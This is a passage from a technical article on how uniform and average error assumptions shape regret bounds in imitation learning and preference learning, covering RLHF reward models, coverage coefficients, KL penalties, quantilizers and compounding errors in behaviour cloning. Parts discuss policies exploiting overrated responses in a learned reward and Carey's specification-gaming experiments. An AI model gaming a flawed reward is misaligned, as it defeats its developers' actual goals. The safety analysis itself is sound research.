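# Uniform and average error conditions in the theory of imitation and preference learning

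## What do these theorems assume about a learner's errors?

Imitation learning and preference learning are two ways to train a system for a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. In imitation learning, the system copies recorded demonstrations by an expert. In preference learning, people compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they favour. Theorems for both methods bound how far the trained system can fall short of a good one, given a bound on its errors. Some require the error to be small on every possible input, while others require it to be small only on average over the training data. The difference matters because training can usually achieve a small average error but cannot in general show that the largest error is small.

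### An imitator and a language model

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a car in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, by showing it a human player's driving. At each step the program faces a state, here the image on the screen, and picks an action, here a steering command. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

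To compare drivers we need a true reward, for example a score for staying on the track. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward that a policy collects over an episode. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is then $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is some comparison policy. For an imitator the natural comparison is the expert. (Papers on imitation often count costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign.)

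The simplest way to build the imitator is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised prediction. Engineers record the states that the expert visits and the action the expert takes in each, fit a model that predicts the action from the state, and let the model drive. In symbols, behaviour cloning looks for the policy with the smallest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

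where $D$ is the distribution of states under the expert's driving and $\ell(s,\pi)$ might be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in state $s$. Nothing in this expression refers to the states the program will reach once it steers for itself. Supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come independently from one distribution, and as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out, imitation breaks that assumption because the policy influences its own future inputs. A car that has drifted onto the grass sees images that a good driver never recorded.

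For a language model, the state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual set-up as a one-step problem in which prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model gives one answer, which receives one score and has no effect on the next prompt. The horizon $H$ is therefore 1. If each token (a word or fragment of a word) is instead treated as a separate action, $H$ is the length of the response. The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ can represent, for example, agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker or passing a set of software tests (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). Regret is defined as before, but $\pi^*$ can now be any policy with a high true reward, not only an expert whose behaviour was recorded.

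### From comparisons to a policy

Preference data do not contain $r^*$. They contain records of which of two responses a person preferred, so the theory needs a link between rewards and choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

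Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response with a reward one unit higher wins about 73% of the time, and two units higher about 88%. Since only the difference matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the win probabilities, so a reward model can at best recover $r^*$ up to a constant for each prompt. Under this preference model, no reward function can reproduce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

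Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the recorded comparisons, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The second stage starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and searches for a policy that maximises

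$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the new policy's own responses. It grows as the new policy moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how much weight it gets.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the best-known early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), built at OpenAI. About 40 contractors did the labelling. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which is behaviour cloning. It then fitted a reward model to rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and finally optimised the cloned model against that reward on 31,000 prompts with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of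 the ranked responses came from the cloned models, but in the last step the reward model had to score responses from a policy that PPO was changing to raise those scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training steps, which Lambert's book sets out, but the responses a reward model has to score still change in this way whenever developers optimise a policy against it.

### Uniform and average error

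Let $e(z)$ be the size of the learner's error on an input $z$. For the driving program, $z$ is a state and $e(z)$ is the probability of departing from the expert's action. For a reward model, $z$ is a prompt with a response and $e(z) = |\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)|$. A uniform error condition is

$$\max_z\, e(z) \le \varepsilon,$$

where the maximum runs over all inputs, including those that never appear in the data. An average error condition is

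$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[e(z)] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{or, in squared form,} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[e(z)^2] \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Work on rewards mostly uses the squared form, with responses drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Huang and colleagues call it "arguably the most common formulation" of the mismatch between a learned reward and the true one.

The two conditions can give wildly different verdicts on the same model. Suppose that one prompt has five possible responses:

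| Response | Probability under $D$ | True reward | Learned reward | Error | Probability × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 0.0999 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_4$ | 0.0001 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| $y_5$ | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The average squared error is 0.01, so the model satisfies the average condition with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but its uniform error is 50. A policy that always returns the response with the highest learned reward will pick $y_5$, or $y_4$ if it is restricted to responses that occur in the data. Both have a true reward of 0, compared with 1 for $y_1$.

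The row for $y_4$ follows a construction in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), in which a response with probability $1/n^4$ has a learned reward that is too high by $n$. This response adds $n^2/n^4 = 1/n^2$ to the average squared error. As $n$ grows, the average error goes to zero, while the largest error grows without limit. The table uses $n = 10$.

### Why training certifies only the average

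A supervised learner minimises its average loss on a sample. Statistical theory then shows that, with enough independent examples, the average loss on the sample is close to the average loss on the distribution that produced it. For preference data, Song and colleagues quote a bound of this kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected squared error of the reward model on the difference between two responses is at most

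$$\frac{c\,\kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $\kappa$ reflects the curvature of the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. Ten times as many comparisons cut the bound to a tenth. But the expectation on the left is over pairs of responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, however large $N$ is. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise gives its basic bound only for comparisons drawn independently from a single distribution, and its bound requires a reweighted training loss when the distribution shifts.

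An average does limit the error on any one input, though only in proportion to how common that input is. If the average squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then $D(z)\,e(z)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ for each $z$, and so

$$e(z) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{D(z)}}.$$

For $y_4$ the limit is $0.1/0.01 = 10$, which is exactly the error in the table. For $y_5$ there is no limit. A small average error therefore implies a small uniform error when there are few inputs and all are common. Language models are far from meeting these conditions. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability $2^{-100}$, and the limit on its error is about $10^{15}$ times $\varepsilon$.

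Held-out tests have the same weakness, since they too are averages over a sample. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 fresh responses from $D$ and can somehow observe their true rewards. About nine times in ten, $y_4$ will not be among them, and the measured error will be zero. A held-out test catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it provides little information about inputs that the source of the examples rarely or never produces. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from users who were absent from the training data, but for their main measure those prompts came "from the same source as our training distribution".

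A test is more informative when it samples the behaviour of the policy being evaluated. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the final policy's own responses, which is better evidence about that policy than the reward model's accuracy on old comparisons. Likewise, an evaluator can let the driving program steer and count its mistakes in the states it reaches. Both tests average over a more relevant distribution, but the average can still be good despite a large error on a rare prompt or an unusual stretch of road.

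Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The common claim that it is equivalent to RLHF often rests on the assumption that the reward implied by the DPO policy equals the true reward at every prompt and response. Song and colleagues call a pointwise guarantee of this sort "unrealistic in reality", and regard accuracy on the training distribution as the best that one can hope for from a supervised learner. This seems right about what supervised learning guarantees in general, though models don't always fail on unfamiliar inputs. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, which were very rare in its fine-tuning data, but a small training error doesn't prove that a model will generalise in this way.

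Engineers can enforce a uniform bound on the size of the learned reward. Song and colleagues assume such a bound in their analysis of RLHF, and justify it by noting that practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. Clipping the learned rewards in the table to the range from 0 to 1 would reduce the uniform error from 50 to 1, which is still the whole range of the true reward.

### Realizability

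Most of the theorems also assume realizability, meaning that the class of models the learner searches contains the true expert, the true reward or the optimal policy. Realizability constrains the model class, whereas the error conditions constrain the model training selects from it. Even if some reward function in the class matches $r^*$ everywhere, training may still return the one in the table, because $y_4$ and $y_5$ were rare in the data and nothing there distinguished the two functions.

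The bound on reward differences above depends on realizability, because it shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, which is possible only if the class contains $r^*$, up to a constant for each prompt. Without realizability, the error cannot fall below that of the best model in the class, even with unlimited data. Some results allow for this. Ross and colleagues, for instance, state the guarantee for their imitation algorithm in terms of the loss of the best policy in the class, however large that loss is.

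If the class is restrictive enough, realizability can make a learned model accurate on responses that the data do not cover. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, with feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. The true reward is linear in those features with weights 10 and 1, so the rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1. If the data compare only the first two responses, a linear model that learns the gap of 4.5 between them must score the third 4.5 below the second, which is correct. Now suppose that the true reward of the third response were 20, so that no linear function fits all three. The same model would fit the data just as well, but it would rank the best response last. Comparisons of the first two responses cannot distinguish these cases, so here too the guarantee depends on an assumption that the training data do not test.

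### From error to regret

Errors matter in these theorems because they limit regret. Suppose that $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward, and leave the KL penalty aside. Then $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat r$, and a line of algebra gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*].$$

If the uniform error is at most $\varepsilon$, each term on the right is at most $\varepsilon$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ whatever responses the policy gives. A bound on the average error does not by itself imply this, because it averages over $D$, while the two expectations are over the responses of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$.

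Theorems that assume only a bound on average error therefore also need a factor that limits or accounts for the shift between distributions, and their regret bound is the error multiplied by that factor. For behaviour cloning with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, the bound is $H^2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average rate of disagreement with the expert and $H^2$ accounts for the shift. In preference learning the factor is usually a coverage coefficient $C$, which limits how many times more likely a response can be under the policy than in the data. Song and colleagues obtain a regret of order $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root of the average squared error. A policy that always returns $y_4$ makes that response 10,000 times more likely than it was under $D$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is then of order 1,000, although true rewards only run from 0 to 1.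 No finite $C$ exists for a policy that returns $y_5$.

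## How does an average error on one distribution bound the error on another?

Regret depends on the expected error over the responses of two policies, the comparison policy and the learned one, whereas training limits the expected error over the data distribution $D$. Change-of-measure inequalities connect the two. They all rest on the density ratio

$$w(z) = \frac{\pi(z)}{D(z)},$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the probability that the policy produces the input $z$. For a language model, $z$ is a prompt with a response, and if the prompts come from the same source in both cases the ratio is simply $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Suppose that every input the policy can produce has some probability under $D$. Multiplying and dividing by $D(z)$ then gives

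$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_z \pi(z)\,e(z) = \sum_z D(z)\,w(z)\,e(z) = \mathbb{E}_D[w\,e].$$

The error under the policy is therefore an average over the data, with each input weighted by $w(z)$. The identity fails for a policy that returns $y_5$ from the table in the last section, because $y_5$ has probability zero under $D$.

### Four inequalities

A uniform error bound needs no density ratio, since it carries over unchanged to any policy.

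Suppose instead that we know only the average error $\mathbb{E}_D[e]$. Replacing every weight by the largest one, $C_\infty = \max_z w(z)$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le C_\infty\, \mathbb{E}_D[e].$$

A finite limit on $C_\infty$ is uniform coverage.

For the mean squared error, the right tool is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality: the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Applied to $w$ and $e$, it gives

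$$\mathbb{E}_D[w\,e] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}.$$

One factor of $w$ in $\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]$ turns the average over $D$ into an average over $\pi$, so $\mathbb{E}_D[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$. Call this number $C$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}.$$

$C$ is the average coverage coefficient, the density ratio averaged over the policy's own outputs. It never exceeds $C_\infty$, the maximum density ratio. For the policy that always returns $y_4$, both equal 10,000. The root-mean-square error in that example was 0.1, so the bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.1 = 10$, which equals the error of $y_4$. More generally, the two sides of the bound are equal whenever the error is proportional to the density ratio, so a guarantee based only on mean squared error needs some coverage coefficient.

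The chi-squared divergence is the same quantity shifted by one. It measures how far the ratio strays from 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, D) = \mathbb{E}_D[(w-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}_D[w^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_D[w] + 1 = C - 1,$$

because the average of $w$ over $D$ is 1. Some definitions include a factor of one half. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use that version, so their average coverage is one plus twice the divergence. They also state the Cauchy-Schwarz bound for differences in reward between two responses, one from $\pi$ and one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

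In this notation, the KL divergence from the RLHF objective is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\mathrm{KL} \le \log C$. A limit on $C$ therefore limits the KL divergence, but a small KL divergence is compatible with an enormous $C$. What the KL divergence can do for a guarantee comes from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For any $\lambda > 0$,

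$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D) + \log \mathbb{E}_D[\exp(\lambda\, e)]}{\lambda}.$$

The proof takes one line:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_D[\exp(\lambda e)] \ge \log \mathbb{E}_\pi[\exp(\lambda e - \log w)] \ge \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D).$$

The price is the average of $\exp(\lambda e)$, in which a large error weighs far more than it does in the mean squared error. This average is small only if large errors are exponentially rare under $D$, or in other words if the errors have light tails. When the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives

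$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \mathbb{E}_D[e] + s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D)}.$$

A small mean squared error does not make $s$ small.

### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose one response has probability $10^{-6}$ under $D$ and an error of 1, while every other response has an error of 0. The mean squared error under $D$ is $10^{-6}$, so the root-mean-square error is 0.001, which would look excellent on any held-out test. Suppose a policy produces this response with probability 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 among the other responses in the same proportions as $D$. The expected error under the policy is 0.1, a hundred times the root-mean-square error under $D$.

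The density ratio is 100,000 for the bad response and about 0.9 for the rest, so $C = 0.1 \times 100{,}000 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 10{,}001$. The KL divergence is

$$0.1 \log(100{,}000) + 0.9 \log(0.9) \approx 1.06 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of information when the logarithm is natural. The four inequalities then give these bounds:

| Quantities in the bound | Values | Bound on the error under the policy |
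|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 | 1 |
| Average error, largest ratio | 0.000001 and 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error, average ratio | 0.000001 and about 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Average of $\exp(\lambda e)$ at $\lambda = 11.6$, KL divergence | 1.11 and 1.06 | 0.1 |

Three of the bounds equal the true error, so nobody could improve them without further assumptions. The last one is exact only because we know the whole distribution of the errors, and the mean squared error and KL divergence alone would not be enough to compute it. The normal-tail version needs an $s$ of about 0.19, nearly 200 times the root-mean-square error, and gives a bound of about 0.28.

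A rarer bad response shows how little the KL divergence constrains. Suppose its probability under $D$ is $10^{-12}$. A policy with the same KL divergence of 1.06 nats can still produce it with probability 0.045. If its error is still 1, the average error under $D$ is a million times smaller than before, but the error under the policy has only about halved. If its error is 1,000, the root-mean-square error is 0.001 as before, and the error under the policy is 45. Rarer and larger errors can increase the error under the policy without limit, which is how heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward make a KL penalty ineffective.

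Average coverage is easier to satisfy than uniform coverage when a policy seldom visits the places where the ratio is high. If the policy in the original example instead produces the bad response with probability 0.001, the largest ratio is still 1,000, but $C$ is only about 2. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is then 0.0014, compared with a true error of 0.001.

### Which policies must the data cover?

The regret bound adds the error under the comparison policy to the error under the learned one. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error, Cauchy-Schwarz turns this into

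$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \left(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where the superscript marks the policy whose coverage is meant. An analyst is free to choose $\pi^*$, and can pick a policy that the data cover well. But training chooses $\hat\pi$, and it favours policies that the learned reward overrates. Before training, the only safe value for $C^{\hat\pi}$ is its maximum over every policy that the learner might return, which is all-policy coverage.

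A pessimistic learner avoids this by penalizing responses that the data cover poorly, so its regret depends only on $C^{\pi^*}$. Huang and colleagues call this weaker requirement, single-policy coverage, "the gold standard" for learning from a fixed dataset. Under this guarantee, the learned policy competes with any policy the data cover well, but the learner may miss better responses that the data barely contain.

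All of these coefficients can become very large for long responses, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A policy that makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely makes the whole response almost 14,000 times as likely. Engineers can compute the ratio for any response they sample, since both models assign it a probability. An estimate of $C$ from such samples is less reliable, because a few responses missing from the sample may account for most of the average.

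### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built an early safety proposal on the ratio bound. She was concerned about a system with an incomplete objective, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores the possibility of causing a crash. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her 2016 workshop paper, describes the alternative she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the system's objective, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and samples from that fraction.

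Sampling from the top fraction $q$ makes an action at most $1/q$ times likelier than it was under the base distribution $D$. For any cost $c(a) \ge 0$, the bound for average error then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if the cost function is unknown. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher on the objective than a quantilizer.

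A quantilizer limits the ratio itself, whereas a KL constraint limits only the ratio's average logarithm. Apart from rounding at the threshold, a quantilizer with $q = 0.35$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.35) \approx 1.05$ nats, almost the same as the policy in the one-in-a-million example. But the quantilizer's coverage coefficient is 2.9, compared with 10,000 for that policy, and it produces the bad response at most about three times in a million.

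The trusted base distribution may itself contain rare disasters. Suppose that one human action in a million is catastrophic and happens to score well on the objective. A 0.01-quantilizer will take such an action once in 10,000 decisions, which may be far too often for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. It is also hard to show that disasters are rare enough. If 1,000 draws from the base distribution are all harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 0.3%. The quantilizer can multiply that rate by 100, so we can guarantee only that its own disaster rate is below about 30%. The problem is worse if the base distribution is a learned imitation of people, since a small average error still allows rare actions that no person would take.

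MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that much depends on the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Probability ratios multiply over successive choices, so if each of ten actions may be ten times likelier than under the base distribution, a particular sequence of ten may be $10^{10}$ times likelier.

The guarantee also depends on the sign of the part of the reward that the objective omits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the system optimises, and an implicit part $I$, which it is not given. If $I$ is never positive and averages at least $-k$ under the demonstrations, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$ to it. But if $I$ can be arbitrarily large in both directions, large gains may offset large losses in the average. A quantilizer could then discard the gains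 and keep the losses, so only pure imitation retains a guarantee. The inequalities above avoid this problem because they use the absolute value of the error, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed explicit reward. In one, the system controlled a hopping robot and received reward for leaning forward, although the true aim was to stay up and move ahead. Systems that simply maximised the explicit reward did badly on the true one in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. The most selective quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which Carey's theorem applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution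 and could only approximate the ideal policy. There were 380 recorded pinball games, so a quantilizer using the top tenth had 38 to learn from.

### From uniform to average error in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had met the same problem earlier, with estimates of value in place of rewards. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the expected total of future rewards under the best policy, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Given an estimate $\hat V$, a greedy policy picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened a result of Dimitri Bertsekas from 1987 and showed that if $|\hat V(s) - V^*(s)| \le \varepsilon$ in every state, the greedy policy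 loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy, whatever the starting state.

To see why, let $L$ be the greedy policy's largest loss and consider the state where it occurs. According to $\hat V$, the greedy action there is at least as good as the optimal one. Since $\hat V$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in each possible next state, the greedy action is actually worse by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. From the next state on, the greedy policy loses at most another $L$, discounted by $\gamma$. Hence $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which rearranges to $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $198\,\varepsilon$.

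The argument requires $\hat V$ to be accurate at the states the greedy action leads to, and the greedy policy tends to choose actions that lead to states $\hat V$ overrates. Singh and Yee note that nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ without knowing $V^*$. They offer a substitute based on how much $\hat V$ changes after one more step of planning, but this is also a maximum over all states.

Rémi Munos argued in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003) that results based on the largest error had "limited practical range", because most learning methods, including linear regression, minimise a weighted squared error instead. Szepesvari and Munos went further in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, calling it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to require good uniform approximation over the whole state space. With a million equally common states, the largest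 error can be up to 1,000 times the root-mean-square error.

A better route appears in Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*. Munos first bounds the policy's loss $u(x)$ in each state separately, by an average of the errors $v(y)$ in the states that the process reaches from $x$:

$$u(x) \le \sum_y Q(x,y)\,v(y),$$

where $Q(x,y)$ is the probability of reaching $y$ from $x$. Now let the process start from a distribution $\nu$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of the training states. If no state is more than $C$ times likelier under the resulting distribution than under $\mu$, then for any $p \ge 1$

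$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[u^p] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[v^p].$$

This is the ratio bound again, with an extra step to account for movement between states.

Because the learner may follow many different policies in turn, $C$ has to hold for the future states that any sequence of policies could reach. Such constants are called concentrability coefficients, and they are a form of all-policy coverage. They are small when transitions are so random that no policy can concentrate the process in a few states. When transitions are deterministic, they can be as large as the number of states, and the new bound is then no better than the old one. However, Munos gives an example with deterministic transitions in which one of the coefficients remains small.

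Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced the largest density ratio with the ratio's root mean square, which is $\sqrt C$ in the notation used here. Their example is a chain of $N$ states with a policy that drifts towards one end. With uniform data, the largest ratio approaches $N$, while the root mean square approaches $\sqrt N$. Part of that gap comes only from taking the square root, since the average coverage $C$ is also $N$ for a policy that ends up in a single state. Averaging helps more in cases like the variant above with $C \approx 2$, where the policy rarely visits states with a high ratio.

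### When a good model exists but training misses it

Munos and his colleagues replaced the uniform condition on the learned model. A separate line of work keeps a uniform condition but applies it to the model class. It assumes that some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and the learner has to find a good one. This assumption relaxes realizability, which is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. The learner's final error can be much larger than order $\varepsilon$.

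Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied models that are linear in $d$ given features. They assumed that such models uniformly approximate the values of all policies to an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 steps and a million features, this error is of order 0.01. Yet in some problems any learner needs a number of episodes exponential in $H$ to find a nearly optimal policy, even if it knows in advance how every action changes the state. The same assumptions make learning easy when the data distribution is fixed. Du and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from distribution mismatch, since the learner does not know on which distribution it should make its error small. They also describe the older theory's assumption of a finite concentrability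 coefficient as "quite limiting".

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a one-step version. A learner chooses among $k$ actions, each with a feature vector of length 1. Any two of these vectors are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. One action has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The linear function whose weights are the good action's feature vector predicts 1 for that action and between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every other, so it is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere. But the learner cannot identify this function until it tries the good action, which takes about $k/2$ attempts on average. With a million actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 11,000 features are enough to construct such an example.

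If the learner accepts an action that is worse than the best by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, it needs to try relatively few actions. With 100 features, about 630 well-chosen actions are enough to find one within roughly $30\,\varepsilon$ of the best, however many actions there are. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from a change of measure. For a linear function, the squared value at any action is at most $2d$ times the suitably weighted average of the squared values at the chosen actions. So $2d$ serves as $C$, even for actions that the learner has never tried. Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where the test inputs come from the training distribution and the average squared error is of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$ after $n$ examples, so the average error does not amplify $\varepsilon$ as the largest error does.

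*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows, with a class of just two functions, that ordinary regression can amplify the error even with unlimited data. Suppose function A is wrong by 0.01 on every input, while function B is exactly right on 99% of the training distribution and wrong by 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0001, so a tiny reduction in B's error makes least squares select B. If the test inputs all come from that 1%, the density ratio is 100, and B's squared error is about 0.01 while A's is still 0.0001. Amortila and colleagues call this effect misspecification amplification. The test error of least squares can reach $C_\infty\varepsilon^2$ even though a function in the class achieves $\varepsilon^2$ on any distribution.

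Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares the candidates in pairs and counts only inputs on which the two predictions differ by at least some threshold, here 0.03. A and B differ by only 0.01 on the 99% of inputs where B is right, so B's accuracy there doesn't count. They differ by at least 0.09 on the remaining 1%, where A is more accurate, so the method chooses A. In general, the method reduces the test error due to misspecification to order $\varepsilon^2$, with no factor of $C_\infty$, and doesn't require knowledge of the test distribution.

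This is consistent with the needle-in-a-haystack result of Lattimore and colleagues. Uniform data over $k$ actions give a density ratio of $k$ for a policy that always picks the good one, and the number of examples required still grows in proportion to that ratio. The method removes the part of the error that more data cannot reduce. It also requires the class to contain a uniformly accurate function. Amortila and colleagues show that if the best function in the class is accurate only on average, no learner restricted to the class can avoid amplification. For example, if the class contains only B, whose root-mean-square error on the training distribution is 0.01, every such learner must return B.

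## Why do small errors grow when a learner imitates an expert over many steps?

Once a driving program has strayed from the expert's route, its training no longer limits its errors, so a first mistake can lead to many more. Coverage coefficients do not help, because the density ratio is infinite in any state that the learner can reach and the expert never visits. Ross and Bagnell nevertheless proved a bound of $H^2\varepsilon$ for behaviour cloning that needs no coverage assumption. The bound holds because the program can reach an unfamiliar state only by first making a mistake in a familiar one, and the average error limits how often that happens.

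### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert at step $t$, in a state drawn from those the expert visits at that step. The average error over the $H$ steps is $\varepsilon = \frac{1}{H}\sum_t \varepsilon_t$.

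Now let the learner drive. Until its first departure it has taken exactly the actions the expert would have taken, so the probability that the first departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, assume the worst: the learner earns nothing, while the expert would have earned 1 at each of the $H-t+1$ steps that remain. Hence

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{t=1}^H \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \le H\sum_{t=1}^H \varepsilon_t = H^2\varepsilon.$$

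One factor of $H$ is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can spoil. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first sum is about 5 if the error is the same at every step and 10 if all of it falls on the first step.

Regret cannot exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/H$. The supplement to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* extends the result to experts who randomise. For these experts, $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the two policies' action probabilities. With continuous actions, where a learner hardly ever matches the expert exactly, errors can grow exponentially in $H$.

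### A task that attains the bound

Ross and Bagnell also gave a three-state example in which the regret is exactly $H^2\varepsilon$, which Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) describe in detail in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*. Every episode starts in $s_0$. The expert chooses action $a_1$ there, which leads to $s_1$, and then stays in $s_1$ by choosing $a_2$. Choosing $a_2$ in $s_0$ leads to $s_2$, where the expert would choose $a_1$ but which the expert never reaches. Each action has a loss of 1 if it differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise.

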